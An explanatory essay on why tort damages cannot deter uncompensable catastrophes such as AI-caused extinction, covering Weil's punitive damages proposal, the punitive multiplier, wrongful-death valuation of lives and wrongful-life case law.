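# No plaintiffs after extinction, and punitive damages for AI risks that cannot be compensated

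## Why a damages suit cannot follow an extinction

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and collect money for it. It covers nearly every private wrong except breach of contract, including car crashes, punches, trespass, defective products and medical malpractice. Besides compensating the injured, it gives people a reason to be careful, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it does will spend something to avoid that damage. This works only if somebody sues, a court hears the case and the defendant has the money. Some harms are so large that they would leave no plaintiff, no working court or no solvent payer. These harms are *uncompensable*, meaning that nobody can collect damages afterwards, and human extinction is the extreme case.

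Much of the recent interest in the problem comes from artificial intelligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI systems lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible, so the ordinary threat of a lawsuit does little to make developers cautious about them. He proposes a form of punitive damages, meaning damages above the plaintiff's own loss. He was still arguing for it two years later, in a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for that February.

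### How a suit makes people careful

When a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue as the plaintiff. If the cyclist wins, the driver or the driver's insurer pays compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Landes and Posner, two leading figures in the economic study of law, write that these typically include medical expenses and lost income. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil says the damages are meant, in theory, to leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. In a typical American case, the judge decides questions of law and the jury sets the amount.

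A defendant who causes harm is usually liable only if the plaintiff proves negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts tend to take a narrow view of what reasonable care covers. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), a magazine essay, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the injuries they cause however careful they were. American law applies this rule to activities it treats as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks negligence is the only route clearly open at present to people injured by an AI system, and that it is likely to miss the most important decision, which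 is whether to train and release a poorly understood system at all. He would like courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI.

The possibility of a lawsuit affects decisions made before any accident. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a person who faces a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, treats that chance the same as a certain bill for $10,000. So a risk-neutral firm will pay for a precaution whenever it costs less than the expected liability it removes. The table below shows Shavell's figures for an accident that does 100 units of harm, at three levels of care. The last column, added to his figures, covers an accident after which nobody can sue.

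| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Firm's total cost: strict liability | Firm's total cost: negligence | Firm's total cost: nobody can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because the combined cost of precaution and expected harm is lowest there, at 13. Under strict liability the firm pays for both, so moderate care is also its cheapest choice. Under negligence, if courts require moderate care, the firm spends 3 to meet that standard and owes nothing if an accident still happens. The two rules create different incentives when a court can't observe a precaution, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to look, but negligence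 doesn't, because a court is unlikely to find out whether he did.

In the last column, the firm's cheapest choice is to take no care, however large the harm. If the harm rises from 100 to 1,000, high care becomes the best choice for society, with a total cost of 86, against 103 for moderate care and 150 for none. The firm's own costs are still 0 for no care, 3 for moderate care and 6 for high care. A rule that works by making the firm pay damages gives no extra protection against a larger disaster if the firm never has to pay them.

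### No plaintiff, no court, no payer

On the AXRP podcast, Weil calls three kinds of event "practically non-compensable": extinction, a disaster that stops the legal system from functioning, and something like the death of a million people. A damages suit fails in a different way in each case, which affects what might fix the problem.

A damages suit needs a plaintiff, a judge and a company to sue, and extinction would leave none of them. Everyone with a claim would be dead, along with the relatives who might have brought one for them. Even if a developer had put a vast sum in trust for this event, no one would be left to claim it.

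Future generations could not sue either, but for a different reason. Weil counts "all future civilization" among the losses, and the people who would have lived in it would never exist. Somebody might carry on a dead person's claim, but these people would never have held one. The same problem can arise in a catastrophe well short of extinction. If a few million people survived under a functioning government, they could sue over their own losses, but it is hard to see who would sue over the billions of descendants who would never be born.

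If a disaster destroyed the legal system and left survivors, they would have grounds to sue but no court to hear them. They probably couldn't collect damages either, because enforcing a judgment takes officials who can seize assets, banks that hold them and an insurer still in business, and a disaster that closed the courts would be unlikely to leave all of these working.

With a million deaths the plaintiffs and the courts are both still there. The families could sue, and might well win. Only the payer is missing. US regulators put the value of a statistical life, the sum they use for preventing one expected death, at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Weil's understanding is that liability insurance currently tops out at around $10 billion, which would cover a thousand deaths, or a tenth of one percent of the harm. He adds that tort awards for a death run somewhat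 lower than the regulators' figure, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. That shrinks the bill without bringing it anywhere near payable. He also used a much higher ceiling in his article, $1 trillion, and even that is a tenth of the total. Once the award has bankrupted the company, as Weil points out, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. The difference between a hundred thousand deaths and a million is enormous to everyone except the defendant's accountants. (Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof.)

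Even without the threat of a lawsuit, developers have a reason to avoid causing extinction, since they would die too. Weil grants this, but says their own deaths would still matter less to them than the deaths of eight billion people should. This reason also applies to only one of his three cases. If a company's system killed a million strangers, its executives would most likely survive.

Even very unlikely catastrophes can account for most of the expected harm from an AI system. On AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system with one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with eight billion people alive, to 8,000. At $10 million a life, that is $1 billion and $80 billion of expected harm, not counting anyone unborn. A developer with $10 billion of insurance and no other assets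 could expect to pay $1 million for the first risk (one ten-thousandth of $10 billion) and nothing for the second. Weil chose these probabilities to explain the idea and does not defend them as estimates. If extinction were a thousand times less likely, it would account for 8 expected deaths instead of 8,000, and the gap between expected harm and expected payment would be far smaller. But whatever the risk of an uncompensable harm, compensatory damages make the developer pay for little or none of it.

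### Punitive damages and the multiplier

Courts sometimes make defendants pay more than the plaintiff lost, for two different reasons. The older reason is punishment. Catherine Sharkey recounts in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003) that courts historically awarded punitive damages for deliberate wrongs such as assault, libel and malicious prosecution, and the awards are still concentrated in such cases. In a 1996 sample representing the 75 largest US counties, plaintiffs received punitive damages in 4.5 percent of all the trials they won, but in 24 percent of the intentional tort trials they won. On this view, the extra money depends on how badly the defendant behaved, which is why American law generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

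The other reason is that injurers often escape liability. Sharkey describes several ways this happens. A victim may know who caused the injury and still not sue, because the loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer or the wrong is humiliating to describe in public. The injurer may hide, like a company that dumps toxic waste at midnight. Or the harm may be spread so thinly over so many people that no particular person takes it to court. In each case, compensatory damages from successful suits add up to less than the harm done, so the injurer takes too little care. Damages above the plaintiff's loss can make up the difference.

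The two reasons give different answers about who should pay. A developer that took every known precaution and still released a system with some chance of killing a great many people may have done nothing that deserves punishment. But if it has escaped most of the liability for that risk, the second reason applies to it as much as to one that behaved badly. Calandrillo (2012) sees no justification for requiring reprehensible conduct for punitive damages when a defendant has escaped liability, whether by design or by luck. He also warns that huge awards for conduct that is merely offensive can deter too much. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) raise another problem with punishing companies, which is that the money often comes from shareholders and customers rather than from the employees who did wrong.

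Polinsky and Shavell argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Their formula for the amount, which Sharkey quotes, is short. If *h* is the harm and *p* the probability that the injurer will be found liable, then

total damages = *h* × (1/*p*).

Suppose each injury does $100,000 of harm and one victim in four sues and wins. With compensatory damages alone, the firm pays an average of $25,000 per injury, so it has no financial reason to spend $30,000 to prevent one. The multiplier is 1 ÷ ¼, or four. A victim who sues and wins then collects $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive, and the firm's average payment rises to a quarter of that, or $100,000, which equals the harm. The successful plaintiff gets a windfall, but deterrence depends on what the firm expects to pay.

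In practice, *p* is the hard part to estimate, because nobody has counted the injuries that never reached court. For the midnight dumper, Polinsky and Shavell suggest laying pressure sensors across the road to measure traffic at that hour and so estimate how likely a witness would be. If the court's estimate of *p* is too low, the firm overpays and takes more care than the harm warrants.

Even a very large multiplier cannot make a firm expect to pay damages for extinction, because no one would be left to sue. The multiplier grows as *p* shrinks, reaching a hundred for a chance of one in a hundred and a million for one in a million. For any *p* above zero, the firm's expected payment equals the harm, at least on paper, because *p* × *h*/*p* is always *h*. At zero the formula has no value, since it would require dividing by zero. A legislature could not solve this by setting its own figure,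 because a firm with no chance of facing the suit has an expected payment of zero even if the award is a quadrillion dollars. Legal collapse gives the same result, because without a court no one can hold the developer liable.

The multiplier also fails when a disaster kills a million people, but for a different reason. Somebody is nearly certain to sue, so *p* is close to one and the formula gives a multiplier of about one. The award is already correct, but the company can't pay it. If the company could find only $10 billion, quadrupling a $10 trillion judgment wouldn't change what it pays.

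When the multiplier works, it makes an injurer who is caught also pay for the times he escapes. A dumper seen by a witness one night pays for the nights when there was no witness. After an extinction, nobody is left to sue. If anyone is to pay for the risk of it, liability has to attach to a smaller event that came from the same decision to train or deploy the system and left behind a living plaintiff, an open court and a solvent defendant. Weil proposes to "pull forward" the liability to such a near miss. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that this runs into trouble if some of the worst risks are unlikely to give any such warning. A more basic question is whether the law can move the charge for a catastrophe to an event after which somebody can still sue. Courts have long faced a small version of this question, since the victim of an ordinary fatal accident can't sue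 either.

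## Wrongful-death law: claims on behalf of people who can no longer sue

In December 1808, an English court heard *Baker v Bolton and others*, in which a man sued for the loss of his wife's company and help. An accident had thrown them both off the roof of a coach, and she later died. Lord Ellenborough told the jury to compensate the husband for his own bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's company until she died, but for nothing after that. In a civil court, he said, "the death of a human being could not be complained of as an injury". Under this rule, a coach owner owed the husband less the sooner his wife died.

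Lord Ellenborough gave no reasons. *Damages for Wrongful Death*, a later article, suggests that he thought the point was already settled. Under a separate common-law rule, the victim's own right to sue over a personal injury ended when the victim died. Together, the two rules left nobody able to sue over the death itself. Lawyers in a 1942 case before the High Court of Australia were still careful to distinguish the two rules.

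Parliament changed this with the *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, an act "for compensating the Families of Persons killed by Accidents", according to its long title. The preamble states that nobody could then sue over a death, and that it was often right to make the wrongdoer pay. Under the Act, the family could claim for their own losses, but nobody could claim for the dead person's. Judges might eventually have developed a broader right themselves, but according to *Damages for Wrongful Death*, the Act discouraged them from trying. In Queensland, a dependant's claim is still a statutory exception to the rule of 1808, according to the Australian legal journal Hearsay.

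English law later allowed the victim's own claim to survive death too, and the House of Lords case *Rose v Ford* (1937) involved both kinds of claim. A negligent driver injured a 23-year-old woman on 4 August. Surgeons amputated her leg on 6 August, and she died two days later. Her father sued as a dependant, for himself and his wife, under the Fatal Accidents Acts. He also sued as administrator of his daughter's estate, under a 1934 statute.

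### What American courts count

Many American states passed similar laws in the nineteenth century. A wrongful-death statute lets dependants recover the support they have lost, and a survival statute lets the estate recover what the victim lost between injury and death, such as medical expenses and wages. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein found in *Dollars and Death* (2004 working paper, published in a law review in 2005) that most states had one or both kinds of statute.

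All states award damages for lost income, but they measure the loss in two ways. Some count the support the victim would have given the dependants. Others count the estate the victim would have left after a natural lifespan, which is roughly future income minus expenses. Most courts also award money for the survivors' distress and lost companionship, and for any pain the victim felt before dying.

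None of this covers the value of the life to the person who lost it. Lawyers call that value *hedonic loss*, and in 2004 Posner and Sunstein counted only five states that allowed damages for it: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. New Mexico allows them under its wrongful-death statute, and the other four under court decisions, among them *Katsetos v. Nolan* (1976) in Connecticut and *Montalvo v. Lapez* (1994) in Hawaii. Mississippi's courts briefly allowed such damages until the legislature overruled them. The law elsewhere had not changed much when Michael Pressman wrote in the Hastings Law Journal that plaintiffs typically cannot recover for this loss.

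Leaving it out produces odd results. If a victim had no future income, no spouse and no dependants, and died without feeling pain, the formal rules give the estate nothing, or just enough for a funeral. Posner and Sunstein cite a Mississippi case, *McGowan v. Wright* (1988), and point out that many people fit this description, including retired people living on savings and homeless people. In states that count only dependants' losses, most children fit it too. In practice, juries often award something anyway, and the amounts vary widely. Among the verdicts and settlements the paper lists, the death of a 77-year-old in New York brought $10,000 and that of an 81-year-old in the District of Columbia brought $1.75 million.

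Regulators, by contrast, try to measure what living is worth to the person at risk, and leave out income lost to dependants. They start from the small risks people accept for money. If workers want an extra $600 a year to take a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $6 million for one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life, and agencies generally use the same number regardless of a person's age or income. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) put it at $9.6 million, for a base year of 2015. Prices have risen since, so a round $10 million is, if anything, low.

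Posner and Sunstein compared court awards for deaths with the values agencies placed on a life over roughly the same years. In a sample of 2001 cases from large US counties, the average award for a death was about $3.8 million and the median was $961,000. The agencies' values averaged $5.4 million. A company deciding how careful to be should look at the average award, since that is what it can expect to pay per death, and by that measure the gap doesn't look enormous. But a few huge verdicts pull the average up, and plaintiffs often collect less than the jury awards. Posner and Sunstein cite Ivy Broder's work on million-dollar verdicts, in which plaintiffs received about 57 percent of the money. They want courts to count the victim's own loss as well as the dependants', and they say their reforms would at least double the average award.

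On AXRP, Weil called the omission of the victim's own loss a "weird quirk of tort law". He would fix it anyway, but said it matters more for catastrophic risk. The omission is less of a quirk if damages are meant to compensate people because, as Pressman notes, the victim is dead, and arguably no sum of money can make that up to him. If damages are meant to make people careful, it doesn't matter that the victim can't be compensated, because the defendant's care depends on how much he expects to pay.

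### When nobody survives

Wrongful-death law lets a survivor sue when the victim no longer can, but an extinction would leave no survivors. The usual way of valuing a death causes problems even after a near miss, when people are still alive to sue.

Suppose an AI system kills three people in a way that could have killed everyone, and a court wants the developer to pay for the larger risk. The court must then put a value on eight billion deaths that didn't happen. If it measures only what survivors would have lost, that value is zero, because there would have been no survivors. The developer would pay for the three deaths but nothing extra for risking everyone else's.

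Damages start to shrink well before everyone is dead. If a parent who gives a spouse and two children $40,000 a year in support dies alone with 20 working years left, the family loses $800,000, ignoring interest. If all four die together, nobody is left to lose that support. Other relatives may still have claims for grief, but the largest part of the damages is gone, even though the accident killed four people instead of one. The fund that Congress set up for families after the attacks of September 11, 2001 avoided part of this problem. On top of lost earnings, it allowed $250,000 for each victim, regardless of how many relatives were left, and another $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child.

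In states that measure damages by the loss to the victim's estate, damages for extinction would, in theory, be above zero. A court could still estimate what eight billion people would have earned and subtract what they would have spent. But the result is roughly what they would have saved, which seems a perverse way to measure the end of humanity. Someone who would have earned a good living, spent all of it and enjoyed every year would add nothing to the damages.

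Most states leave the loss to the victims themselves out of wrongful-death damages. The value of a statistical life is the obvious way to measure that loss. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recommends using it as the price of a life in companies' safety decisions, regulators' penalties and punitive damages. It also fits a near miss better than an ordinary death. A jury that awards $10 million for a particular person's death is pricing something that person would probably not have sold at any price. After a near miss, nearly everyone is alive, and the court has to value the risk they ran. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of dying is worth $10 to each of the eight billion people who bear it.

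Most of those people are much poorer than the American workers whose wages produced the $10 million, and would accept the same risk for less money. US agencies face a domestic version of this difficulty, and *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) explains that they apply one number to rich and poor alike. Supporters say this treats people as equals, while critics object strongly. According to Posner and Sunstein, American tort law implicitly values foreigners' lives below American ones unless the foreigners die in the United States. Even a court that counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States would reach $3.4 quadrillion for their deaths (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion).

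### Eight billion lives in dollars

The table compares several ways to value everyone now alive with a well-known estimate by Richard Posner, the federal judge who was Landes's coauthor and is Eric Posner's father. The rows for tort awards treat the 2001 figures as a standard amount per death, even though those figures mostly reflect losses to survivors, and extinction would leave no survivors. The last column multiplies each total by one in a million, the chance of extinction in Weil's illustration.

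| Measure | Value per life | Lives counted | Total | At one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors' losses, with no survivors | $0 | 8 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Richard Posner's estimate (2004) | $50,000 | 12 billion | $600 trillion | $600 million |
| Median US tort award, 2001 | $961,000 | 8 billion | $7.7 quadrillion | $7.7 billion |
| Average US tort award, 2001 | $3.8 million | 8 billion | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
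| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |

Posner's figure of $600 trillion comes from his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner took the six billion people then alive, doubled the number to allow for future lives and valued each life at $50,000. The $50,000 is surprising because Posner accepted the usual estimates of a few million dollars for a life in a rich country.

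He used a lower value for two reasons. First, much of the world is poor. According to the Harvard Crimson, he declined to simply multiply $7 million, a typical American figure, by the world's population, partly because the same method would give a much lower value in poorer countries. The second reason, which accounted for most of the reduction, was his view that the value of a life should fall by a factor of a hundred when the probability of death is below one in a million. He argued that the studies behind the usual values don't cover such tiny risks, that people tend to ignore them, and that people's willingness to pay, which changes unevenly when risks are large, might also do so when they are very small.

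Parson finds none of this persuasive, and I think the arithmetic is on his side.

 

The amount people will pay to avoid a risk already shrinks as the risk gets smaller. If a life is worth $5 million, avoiding a one-in-ten-million chance of dying is worth 50 cents. Posner's adjustment reduces this to half a cent, so it counts the smallness of the risk twice. Parson points out that people tend to overestimate small risks, rather than ignore them, when the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded.

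The adjustment also makes Posner's price for some smaller disasters higher than his price for extinction. He priced an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, because its estimated probability was high enough for him to use $2 million per life. In a talk that Reason reported, he priced a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which included $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

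Posner used the reduced value only to set a lower bound, and he still concluded that society should do more about the risks in question. Parson estimates that conventional values would raise the $600 trillion by a factor of 40 to 100, to between $24 quadrillion and $60 quadrillion. A lower bound is harmless when it already supports the conclusion, but it could do a lot of harm in a damages trial, where the two sides are disputing the amount. Weil's one chance in a million is exactly Posner's threshold. The 8,000 expected deaths in his example come to $40 billion at $5 million each and $400 million at $50,000 each. A defendant whose expert persuaded the jury that the risk was just under one in a million would therefore reduce the damages by about 99 percent.

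A reviewer for the Mises Institute argued that the $600 trillion figure shows Posner's approach to be absurd, because nobody can put a dollar value on such losses. The objection has some force, since none of the totals in the table is a sum that anyone could pay or would accept. But a court that declined to choose a number would in effect set damages at zero, and the developer would pay nothing for taking the risk.

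The sums in the table are large even without counting anyone unborn. Economists who study government spending have reached a similar conclusion. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, Andrew Leigh describes the economist Charles Jones's model of how much society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. In the model's baseline case, a society whose members care nothing for future generations should still spend more than 8 percent of GDP a year. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, likewise argues that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies many precautions without appealing to the distant future.

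Posner's doubling includes the unborn, but only as many of them as there were people alive. The number of future people counted affects the total far more than whether each life is valued by a tort award or as a statistical life. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) puts the total for all present and future lives at $150 quintillion, using the same $50,000 per life, which is 250,000 times Posner's figure. Wrongful-death law does not cover these future people, because every claim it recognises requires the death of someone who was once alive.

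## Wrongful-life suits: courts asked to compare existence with nonexistence

In a wrongful-life suit, a child claims that they would not have been born but for the defendant's negligence. Usually, a doctor misses a diagnosis or a laboratory misreads a test, and a couple with reason to worry hear that all is well. They conceive a child or continue a pregnancy, and the child is born with a serious condition. The negligence didn't cause the condition, and better treatment wouldn't have prevented it, but competent advice would have led the parents to avoid the birth.

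The parents have a claim of their own, which American lawyers call *wrongful birth*. They can often recover the extra cost of caring for the child and, in some states, damages for their distress. Courts find this claim easier than the child's because the parents would have existed either way. A court can compare the life they have with the life they would have had, but the child had no other life to compare.

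A child can sue over negligence that occurred before the child existed. American courts let a child sue over an injury suffered in the womb, and an Illinois court allowed a suit over a blood transfusion the mother had received before she conceived. In those cases the child would otherwise have been born healthy.

### The American cases

In the 1963 Illinois case *Zepeda v. Zepeda*, a healthy son sued his father for causing him to be born illegitimate. The court refused to create a new tort of "wrongful life", partly because it feared how many people might sue. Four years later, a court considered the claim of a child with severe disabilities.

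Sandra Gleitman was two months pregnant in April 1959 when she told her obstetrician, Robert Cosgrove, that she had recently had German measles. She testified that he said it would have no effect on the child. Her son Jeffrey was born that November with serious defects of sight, hearing and speech. Cosgrove testified that he had warned her of a 20 percent risk and told her he didn't think it proper to destroy four healthy babies because the fifth would have a defect. In *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that her account was true and that she could have obtained an abortion somewhere without breaking the law, but it still rejected the claims of both the child and his parents.

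The court reasoned that damages measure the difference between the plaintiff's condition and the condition he would have been in without the negligence. For Jeffrey, that meant comparing his life with "the utter void of nonexistence", which the court thought impossible. It added that if anyone could have asked him before his birth, he would almost surely have chosen life with defects over no life. The parents lost too, because the court would not award damages for the lost chance to end an embryo's life.

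New York's highest court decided two such cases together in *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978). Dolores Becker was 37 when she conceived, and she alleged that her doctors never mentioned the higher risk of Down's syndrome at her age or the test for it. Hetty Park had lost a baby to a kidney disease, and she alleged that her doctors told her the chance of recurrence was "practically nil". Her second child had the same disease and died at two and a half. Judge Jasen, writing for the majority, began with the 1808 rule against suing over a death and observed that the law had come full circle. He allowed the parents' claims for the cost of care, but not the children's claims. He wrote that whether it is better never to have been born was a mystery for "the philosophers and the theologians".

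The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which removed one of New Jersey's reasons for rejecting parents' claims. In *Berman v. Allan* (1979), the New Jersey Supreme Court let parents recover for their distress, and two years later it added extraordinary medical expenses. The court in *Berman* still rejected the child's claim, reasoning that life even with a major handicap is more precious than no life. The US Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, which weakened the support *Roe* had given to parents' claims.

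An intermediate appeal court in New York accepted the claims of the Becker and Park children in 1977, but Jasen's court reversed the decision the next year. In 1980 a child named Shauna Curlender won on appeal in California. Her parents had taken blood tests to find out whether they carried the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, and according to the complaint the laboratory gave them inaccurate results. Shauna had the disease and a life expectancy of four years. She sought the costs of her care, damages for her suffering and for the loss of 72.6 years of life, and $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers alleged that the country's leading authority on the disease had warned the laboratory that its procedures were inaccurate.

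In *Curlender v. Bio-Science Laboratories* (1980), the California Court of Appeal allowed a child with Tay-Sachs disease to seek damages for her costs and for the suffering she would undergo during her life. It refused to compensate her for the decades of a normal lifespan that she would not live, because she never had any prospect of them. The judges saw no need to consider that she might never have existed if the testing had been careful. They also suggested that a child might sue parents who knowingly went ahead with such a pregnancy, but the California legislature soon barred those suits. The laboratory settled in October 1981, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Baby Had Tay-Sachs*. A jury later found the family's doctor 1 percent responsible, and he had to pay $9,840, according to the newspaper's *Doctor Found Only 1% Liable in ‘Wrongful Life’ Award*.

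### The compromise in *Turpin v. Sortini*

The Supreme Court of California rejected most of that reasoning two years later, in *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). In September 1976, James and Donna Turpin had their daughter Hope's hearing tested at a hospital in Fresno. The complaint alleged that the staff negligently reported normal hearing when she was totally deaf from a hereditary condition. That December, the Turpins conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also born deaf. They did not learn that Hope was deaf until October 1977.

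Joy sought *general damages* for being born deaf rather than "as a whole, functional human being", and *special damages* for the extra teaching, training and hearing equipment she would need. The court allowed only the special damages.

The court thought the judges in Shauna Curlender's case had made the wrong comparison. Joy never had a chance of being born with normal hearing, so she had to claim that being deaf was worse than never existing. The court doubted that any jury would believe this, although it accepted that someone might reasonably think so about some of the most painful hereditary diseases. Even for those diseases, it saw no rational way for jurors to decide whether the child had been injured or how much to award in damages.

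A rule about incidental benefits made the calculation harder. If a defendant's negligence also benefits the interest that it harmed, a court subtracts the benefit from the damages. Joy's suffering affected her general well-being, but the same negligence had brought her a life in which she could love people and enjoy things, so the jury would have to subtract one incalculable amount from another. Her claim for hearing equipment was simpler, because the bills were known, nobody would have paid them if she had never been born, and her existence did nothing to reduce them.

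The Supreme Court of California also thought it unfair for payment to depend on whether the parents or the child sued. Parents could already recover these expenses, but a child might go without care that other children received if the parents had died or had no duty to support an adult child.

That was close to what happened in *Procanik by Procanik v. Cillo* (1984), where the Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted the same compromise. Peter Procanik's mother had consulted her doctors about measles early in pregnancy. They misread a blood test and told her she had been immune to German measles since childhood, and Peter was born with defects of his eyes, heart and hearing. In May 1979, a lawyer advised his parents that they had no case. *Berman*, which would have given them one, came out the following month, but the two-year deadline passed before they sued. The court rejected the parents' claim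 as too late. It let Peter claim his medical expenses but not damages for suffering, saying that its decision rested on "the needs of the living". New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.50F* is now the state's standard jury instruction for these cases.

The compromise is hard to defend logically. Justice Mosk, dissenting in California, wanted to keep the *Curlender* rule and complained that the majority allowed one part of the damages for a tort and refused the rest, without any principle for separating them. If being born did not injure Joy, it is unclear why the defendants owed her anything. Justice Schreiber of New Jersey reasoned this way and would have awarded nothing to the child in that state's case. But the compromise puts a large and fairly predictable cost on the negligent party. The Supreme Court of New Jersey thought medical expenses alone would carry "a sufficient sting" to deter malpractice.

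### Other countries

In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), England's Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a girl with the same syndrome as Peter Procanik. The judges would not recognise a duty to a fetus to end its life, and Lord Justice Ackner feared that liability would put doctors under subconscious pressure to advise abortions in doubtful cases. A 1976 statute had already barred such claims by children born after it took effect. A 1990 amendment made an exception for fertility clinics, so a child born with Tay-Sachs can sue over negligent embryo selection but not over a negligent test during pregnancy.

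France briefly allowed wrongful-life claims. Nicolas Perruche's mother had told her doctors that she would end the pregnancy if she had German measles, and they wrongly reassured her. In November 2000, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that Nicolas could recover damages for the harm resulting from his disability. Disability groups and doctors protested, and in March 2002 Parliament passed a law stating that nobody may claim damages for the mere fact of being born. The law also stopped parents from recovering the lifelong costs of the disability from the doctor, leaving them to the social security system.

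The Dutch Supreme Court allowed a child's claim in 2005. A midwife in Leiden had failed to arrange genetic testing even though Kelly Molenaar's mother had told her about a chromosomal disorder in the father's family. Kelly was born with severe mental and physical disabilities. The court awarded damages to Kelly and her parents, including compensation for Kelly's suffering. It denied that the award treated her existence as the injury.

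In Australia, Alexia Harriton sued a doctor who had failed to diagnose her mother's German measles. The High Court dismissed her appeal by six votes to one in *Harriton v Stephens* (2006). The majority thought it was impossible to compare her life with nonexistence. Justice Kirby dissented, objecting that the result protected negligent doctors from paying for serious and foreseeable suffering.

Israel allowed these suits from 1986, although its judges disagreed about how to measure the damages. Its Supreme Court abolished the child's claim in *Hammer v. Amit* (2012), but instead let parents recover the costs of the disability for the child's whole expected life.

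| Ruling | Could the child recover for suffering? | Could the child recover extra costs? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gleitman* (New Jersey, 1967) | No | No |
| *Becker* (New York, 1978) | No | No |
| *Curlender* (California, 1980) | Yes | Yes, if the parents had not |
| *Turpin* (California, 1982) | No | Yes |
| *McKay* (England, 1982) | No | No |
| *Procanik* (New Jersey, 1984) | No | Yes |
| *Perruche* (France, 2000) | Yes, until the 2002 law | Yes, until the 2002 law |
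| Kelly Molenaar (Netherlands, 2005) | Yes | Yes |
| *Harriton* (Australia, 2006) | No | No |
| *Hammer* (Israel, 2012) | No | No, but the parents could |

Two later rulings favoured children without settling how existence compares with nonexistence. The first, from England's High Court in December 2020, concerned Evie Toombes, who was born with a form of spina bifida. She alleged that her mother's doctor had not properly advised her mother about taking folic acid before conceiving. With that advice, her mother would have waited and had a genetically different child later. The court held that the 1976 statute still permitted the claim, because it covers events before conception that affect a parent's ability to have a healthy child. The second, from Washington's Supreme Court in 2022, concerned a woman whose clinic had given her a flu vaccine instead of a contraceptive injection. The court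 held that she and her disabled daughter could recover the costs of the disability, even though she had wanted the injection only to avoid pregnancy.

### Three grounds of refusal

Judges who reject the child's claim give some combination of three reasons: doctors have no duty to prevent a birth, nobody can compute the damages, and life is always better than no life.

The argument that doctors owe the child no duty has been the least successful ground for rejecting these suits in the United States. The defendants in both *Turpin* and *Procanik* accepted that they owed the child a duty of care. The duty at issue was to give the parents accurate information and leave the decision to them, not to perform an abortion. Justice Handler, who dissented in part in *Procanik*, described the injury as the doctors taking away the parents' chance to decide on the child's behalf. He also thought that the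 shock of an unexpected diagnosis could leave parents less able to cope, and that the child should be able to recover damages for the resulting "impaired childhood".

A related argument is that the doctor didn't cause the disability. In *Becker v. Schwartz*, Wachtler (1978) would have rejected even the parents' claim because the child had inherited the condition. But the doctor's mistake did cause the medical bills, in the ordinary sense that competent advice would have prevented them.

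Courts rejected the parents' claims in *Gleitman* and the child's claim in *Berman* because of the sanctity of life. The Supreme Court of California found that reasoning too sweeping. California had already passed a law letting terminally ill adults refuse life-sustaining treatment, which assumed that some people might reasonably prefer death to the life they had left. The court also couldn't see how paying for a disabled child's care would deny the value of that child's life. The FindLaw column *better to have never been born* attributes the decisions in *Becker* and a later New York case, *Paretta v. Medical Offices for Human Reproduction*, to flawed philosophical assumptions about existence. In *Paretta*, an egg donor and the father both carried the gene for cystic fibrosis. The trial court let the parents, but not the baby, sue the doctors for negligence.

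The objection that damages cannot be computed has lasted longest. In a partial dissent in *Gleitman*, Chief Justice Weintraub wrote that "man, who knows nothing of death or nothingness" could not know whether the child would have been better off unborn. Justice Jacobs, also dissenting, replied that juries put a dollar value on pain and suffering every day, although pain has no market price. He relied on *Story Parchment* (1931), in which the US Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer shouldn't escape paying merely because his own wrong made the damages hard to measure. The Supreme Court of California answered that *Story Parchment* concerned the size of an admitted injury. In a wrongful-life suit, the parties dispute whether there was any injury.

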